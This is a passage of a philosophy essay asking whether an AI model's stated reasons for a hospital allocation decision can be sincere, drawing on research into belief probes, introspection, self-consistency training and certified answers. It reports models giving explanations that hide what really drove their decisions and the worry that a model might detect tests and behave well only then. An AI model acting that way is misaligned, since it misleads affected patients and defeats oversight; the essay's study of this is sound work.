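There may still be some hope of reading a model's beliefs. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four criteria for calling what a probe finds a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

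| Criterion | What it requires | How it might apply to the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about settled facts the model should know | It is right about facts in the patients' files |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when someone rewords, negates or combines sentences | "Ben's risk is higher than Ana's" and "Ana's risk is lower than Ben's" get the same verdict |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A probe trained on geography also works on medical records |
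| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Switching "Ben's risk is higher" from true to false changes whom the model picks |

Early probes did badly on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein tested one that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". They accept that language models may have nothing that meets the criteria, and think that describing the models as having beliefs wouldn't be very useful in that case.

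Even a good probe might miss the belief that matters most to public reason. Rawls and Schwartzman want the speaker to believe that her reason is sufficient, so the model would have to believe that a higher risk of an emergency justifies giving Ben the place. Researchers have to check a probe against facts that nobody disputes, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" for that reason. Researchers might trust a probe on moral questions if it worked uniformly across many subjects, but they would have no agreed answers to check it against. Even if the model did believe that the risk justified its choice, it could still have picked Ben for his address. Herrmann and Levinstein raise this worry about models that interview job applicants, which could rely on race and justify their recommendations on other grounds.

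Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, goes further and argues that present language models can't assert anything, so they can't assert anything sincerely. In outline:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect". She is disposed to take proper account of what her listener wants from the conversation, and to speak accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of this respect.
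3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
5. So present language models can't assert anything.

The second step appeals to fairness. If a person respects her collaborator as a partner, he owes her the same respect, and would be "mooching" if he withheld it. Almotahari thinks nobody owes a language model this kind of respect, so the model can't have been showing it to us.

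The argument is unlikely to convert anyone, because someone who already thinks that models cooperate will probably not grant that we owe models nothing. The philosophers Freiman and Miller also object that travellers learn as much from a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker as from an employee saying the same words. Almotahari can accept that travellers learn something, because people also learn the time from a reliable clock without the clock giving them its word.

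If Ana's letter is like a clock, it is neither sincere nor insincere. She can complain that it is wrong, as she could about a stopped clock, but nobody has given her their word. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, instead understands machine speech as a kind of make-believe, while *Chatting with Bots* proposes an intermediate category of "proto-assertors".

### Reporting one's own weights

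Ana might not care whether the model has beliefs if it can reliably report what drives its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each facing one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character picked whichever option had the higher

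score = Σ weight × attribute value

The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess the weights.

The researchers then gave the models new choices and worked out statistically which weights they were using. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute.

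| Reported weights compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose for new characters, based on their own assumptions about those characters' tastes, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80. So on this task, the trained models' reports of their weights were almost as accurate as the best found in people.

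A high correlation may still not reassure Ana much. Suppose the hospital's model weighs five attributes and its report is right or nearly right about four of them.

| Attribute | Weight in use | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 80 | 80 |
| Benefit | 50 | 60 |
| Past spending | 30 | 20 |
| Age | −20 | −10 |
| Distance from the clinic | −60 | 0 |

The correlation here is 0.90, higher than any in the study, yet the self-report omits the large penalty for living far away. A hospital that relied on self-reports would have to check the error on each attribute, especially those it has promised not to use.

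Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspected their own internal states. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the weights correctly without any such inspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which they call privileged access. It must also come from "second-order computation", meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. A program that prints "my activity was altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be reliable without meeting the second requirement.

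Singh and colleagues used these conditions to re-examine two other experiments. In the first, language models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well, so the models may not have needed access to that activity. In the second, models had detected when researchers injected a concept into their activity. Singh and colleagues added trials that instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models often reported these as injections too, and still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial when given a separate answer for each, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

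Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activity at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully trained model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier could locate the disturbance better than chance even in a network with random weights. The disturbance therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report it may not be able to report anything subtler, such as why it chose Ben.

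None of this refutes Plunkett and colleagues. Singh and colleagues didn't rerun their experiment and call its controls against guessing strong, but mention that the model's reports may come from stored knowledge about its preferences instead of monitoring at the time. Stored knowledge would be enough for most of Ana's purposes, just as it can help her to hear what a doctor generally looks for in a patient. But if the model had malfunctioned on Ana's file, the report wouldn't help, because it would describe how the model usually decides. The stored knowledge could also go out of date if the hospital retrained the model's decisions without checking its reports.

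In a follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a physical connection between decisions and reports. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and introspection only if it is also accurate. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on similar choices by 100 characters and examined it at two points in training.

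| Training steps | Choices compared with intended weights | Reports compared with weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to decide well long before it could accurately report how it decided, and its reports became accurate without any training on reporting. Smaller models in the same family also learned to make the choices, but their reports never became accurate. So a hospital can't conclude from a model's good decisions that its account of them is accurate.

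Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one model in each pair reporting accurately and the other not. They measured how far each model used the same parts of its added training for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. Auditors could eventually use this measure to decide whether to trust reports they can't check in any other way. For now, it separates groups better than individual models, because the scores overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right answer through a process unconnected to how it chooses. The test also used simple weighted sums of five attributes, and a model that reads whole medical records may not have such a simple set of weights to report.

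### Keeping to the stated reason

A stated reason can also be a commitment. Peters's recruiter makes her reason true by acting on it afterwards, and a hospital could train its model to do the same. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that show up only when someone compares answers. They therefore add a function φ that scores related answers together, and train the model to maximise

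L + λ × average φ

where L is the ordinary training objective and λ sets how much consistency counts. In the simplest version, φ is 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't.

To apply this to stated reasons, the trainer changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and reruns the case. The reasoning is faithful if it fits the model's behaviour in both cases. Pres and colleagues describe a separate constraint for bias, which requires the answer to stay the same when only someone's irrelevant background changes. Both tests should be applied to Ana's letter.

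| Change to Ben's record | What should happen if the letter is right | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| His emergency risk falls below Ana's | Ana gets the place | Ben keeps it |
| He moves to a poorer district, with the same risk | Ben keeps the place | Ana gets it |

The test in the top row can't expose a factor that the letter doesn't mention. The loan models that Arcuschin and colleagues studied might really have responded to the debts they cited while also responding to the applicant's religion. So someone also has to choose which unmentioned factors to test.

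The hospital can remove an inconsistency in two ways, and φ doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the model's letters always cite need, but in 300 of 1,000 test cases the decision followed spending instead, so the average φ is −0.3. The hospital could train the model to state in its letters that spending decided those cases, which Pres and colleagues would call self-description. Or it could train the model to base its decisions on need, which they call self-alignment. Either would bring the average up to 0. Ana would still be refused under self-description, but her letter would give the real reason, while under self-alignment she might get a place.

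Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a consistency test with useless answers, such as letters that always cite "overall clinical need". They suggest training for helpfulness and specificity at the same time. To check the result, the hospital could give past letters to a doctor who hasn't seen the model's latest decisions and ask her to predict its next hundred decisions. If she does no better than chance, the letters haven't committed the model to deciding cases in any particular way.

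Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty. People who judge whether an explanation fits a decision may accept one that is plausible but false, and training would then reward plausibility. A model under strong pressure to be consistent might also form a stable picture of itself, detect when it was being tested, and behave well only then. They answer that deception becomes harder to sustain as the tests become more varied. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on inspectors choosing cases that the model can't detect as tests.

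Even a model that passes every test has only been predictable so far. A promise also gives people a claim when someone breaks it. If the hospital tells Ana that emergency risk decides who gets a place, and next month gives one to someone with a lower risk than hers, she should be able to have her case reopened. The hospital has to provide that right because the model can't.

### Having to answer for what one says

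Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. One with further training to be correct may meet it, but people still can't sanction the model.

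If a doctor gives Ana a false reason, Ana can stop trusting the doctor, complain to the hospital or go to court. Developers already penalise models for false statements during training, but Ana has no part in that, and it's unclear whether adjusting a model's weights is a sanction or just a repair. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related point that someone who asserts something implies, among other things, that she will keep weighing evidence and resolving contradictions if listeners want to discuss it with her.

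Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, tries to build some of this into the system's output. In high-stakes matters, a system could assert or deny a claim only if it also supplied a certificate that the public could inspect and challenge, such as cited records and an auditable calculation. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical claim could be asserted only when someone had a construction that proved it. Jülich also shows that a system that always answers yes or no with a sound certificate must be able to decide every question in its scope. Few systems can do this, so the rest need a third answer.

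Suppose the hospital can show that Ben's risk of an emergency is between 57% and 67%, and Ana's between 45% and 55%. The ranges don't overlap, so the system may assert that Ben's risk is higher. If Ana's range were 50% to 60%, the system would have to return "Undetermined", even if its best estimate of Ben's risk were still higher. Adding the two conditions the clerk left off Ana's record could change the answer again, which Jülich's proposal allows for.

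Jülich designed the rule for claims, but an allocator also has to act, because the last place must go to someone even when the system can't certify who is at greater risk. The hospital would then need another way to decide, such as a doctor's examination, and could truthfully tell Ana that the records didn't show whether she or Ben was at greater risk. That would be more informative than a confident letter based on a tiny difference in scores.

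The rule would also stop the system from settling moral questions on its own. Jülich treats value-laden questions as contested unless someone has publicly declared the standard for answering them. The system could certify that Ben's risk was higher, but it could not certify that risk ought to decide the allocation until people at the hospital had adopted and published that standard.

The main weakness is that a certificate can support a claim that had nothing to do with the decision. Ben's risk may be provably higher even though the model picked him for his spending. The hospital would also have to certify that the model picked Ben because of his risk, by including the results of runs of the model with Ben's risk changed. This evidence would include Ben's medical records, which raises a privacy problem. The Court of Justice's solution in CK's case, letting a court or regulator see protected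 material first, might work here, but then Ana would be trusting someone else to read the certificate.

### Whether the sincerity belongs to the hospital

Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to produce "proxy assertions" on their behalf. If the hospital's director sends Ana the letter, the director is the one who has told Ana something, whether or not the model can assert anything itself. This seems the best way to understand most such letters. It also lets us apply the ordinary idea of sincerity, since the director has beliefs and Ana can hold her responsible.

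The problem remains because knowledge in an institution is scattered. Evans and colleagues imagine a company's spokesperson saying something she believes but other staff know is false. We might say that the company lied even though she didn't. At Ana's hospital, the vendor may know that the model learned from spending, while the director believes it ranks patients by risk. The director can then sign the letter sincerely, and the vendor hasn't lied to Ana because it has told her nothing.

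The director might even prefer not to find out. If she never tests the model, she can go on sincerely signing letters that a week of testing would show to be false. This is an institutional version of strategic delusion, and a rule that requires only sincere belief would reward it. Evans and colleagues' negligence standard works better because it would fault the hospital for any false reason it could feasibly have detected. On this view, an institution is sincere only if it has made a serious effort to find out whether its reasons are true, so the director would have to run the tests of self-report and consistency before she signs.

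The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that a model's reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but should lead into the answer and reflect the true reasoning behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) says that models should not mislead users, either with false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change users' understanding. A hospital can take these documents as statements of the developers' aims, but not as measurements of how the models behave. Tafveez found that even fairly recent models from both companies sometimes gave explanations that didn't match what changed their decisions.

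Anthropic's document also limits its honesty norms to sincere assertions. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, the model isn't lying when the essay departs from its own view. That is sensible for essays, but a hospital that asked a model for the best case for refusing Ana would be making a very similar request. The model could follow its developer's norms, and Ana would still be misled if the hospital presented the result as its reason for refusing her.

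### What public reason demands

Rawls and Schwartzman ask only that speakers believe their reasons are sufficient, while Audi and Neblo also want those reasons to determine what speakers support. Others care most that citizens can assess and contest the reasons. The four accounts meet these demands to different degrees.

| Account | Does the speaker believe the reason is sufficient? | Did the reason drive the decision? | Can others check and contest it? |
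|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what one believes | Only if a probe can find such a belief | Not settled | Not without access to the model |
| Accurate self-report | Not settled | Yes, as far as the report is accurate | Yes, with enough decisions to compare |
| Commitment | Not settled | In later cases, if the commitment holds | Yes, by testing and comparing cases |
| Answerability | Yes, if those who sign believe it | Only if the certificate covers this | Yes |

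Answerability works best for someone who follows Rawls, because it involves people who can believe a reason and defend it. Someone who agrees with Audi also needs accurate self-reports or a tested commitment. The hospital could combine these approaches by having its director adopt and publish a rule, test whether the model follows it, sign the letters, and reopen cases in which the model departed from the rule.

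A reason can be sincere without being one that people with different values could reasonably accept. Suppose the director believes that home care should go to whoever costs the hospital most, because this saves money for everyone. She says so in public, the model follows the rule exactly, and every letter states it accurately. Ana could not accuse anyone of hiding the real reason from her, but she could still object that low spending doesn't mean low need, and the director would have to answer that objection on its merits.
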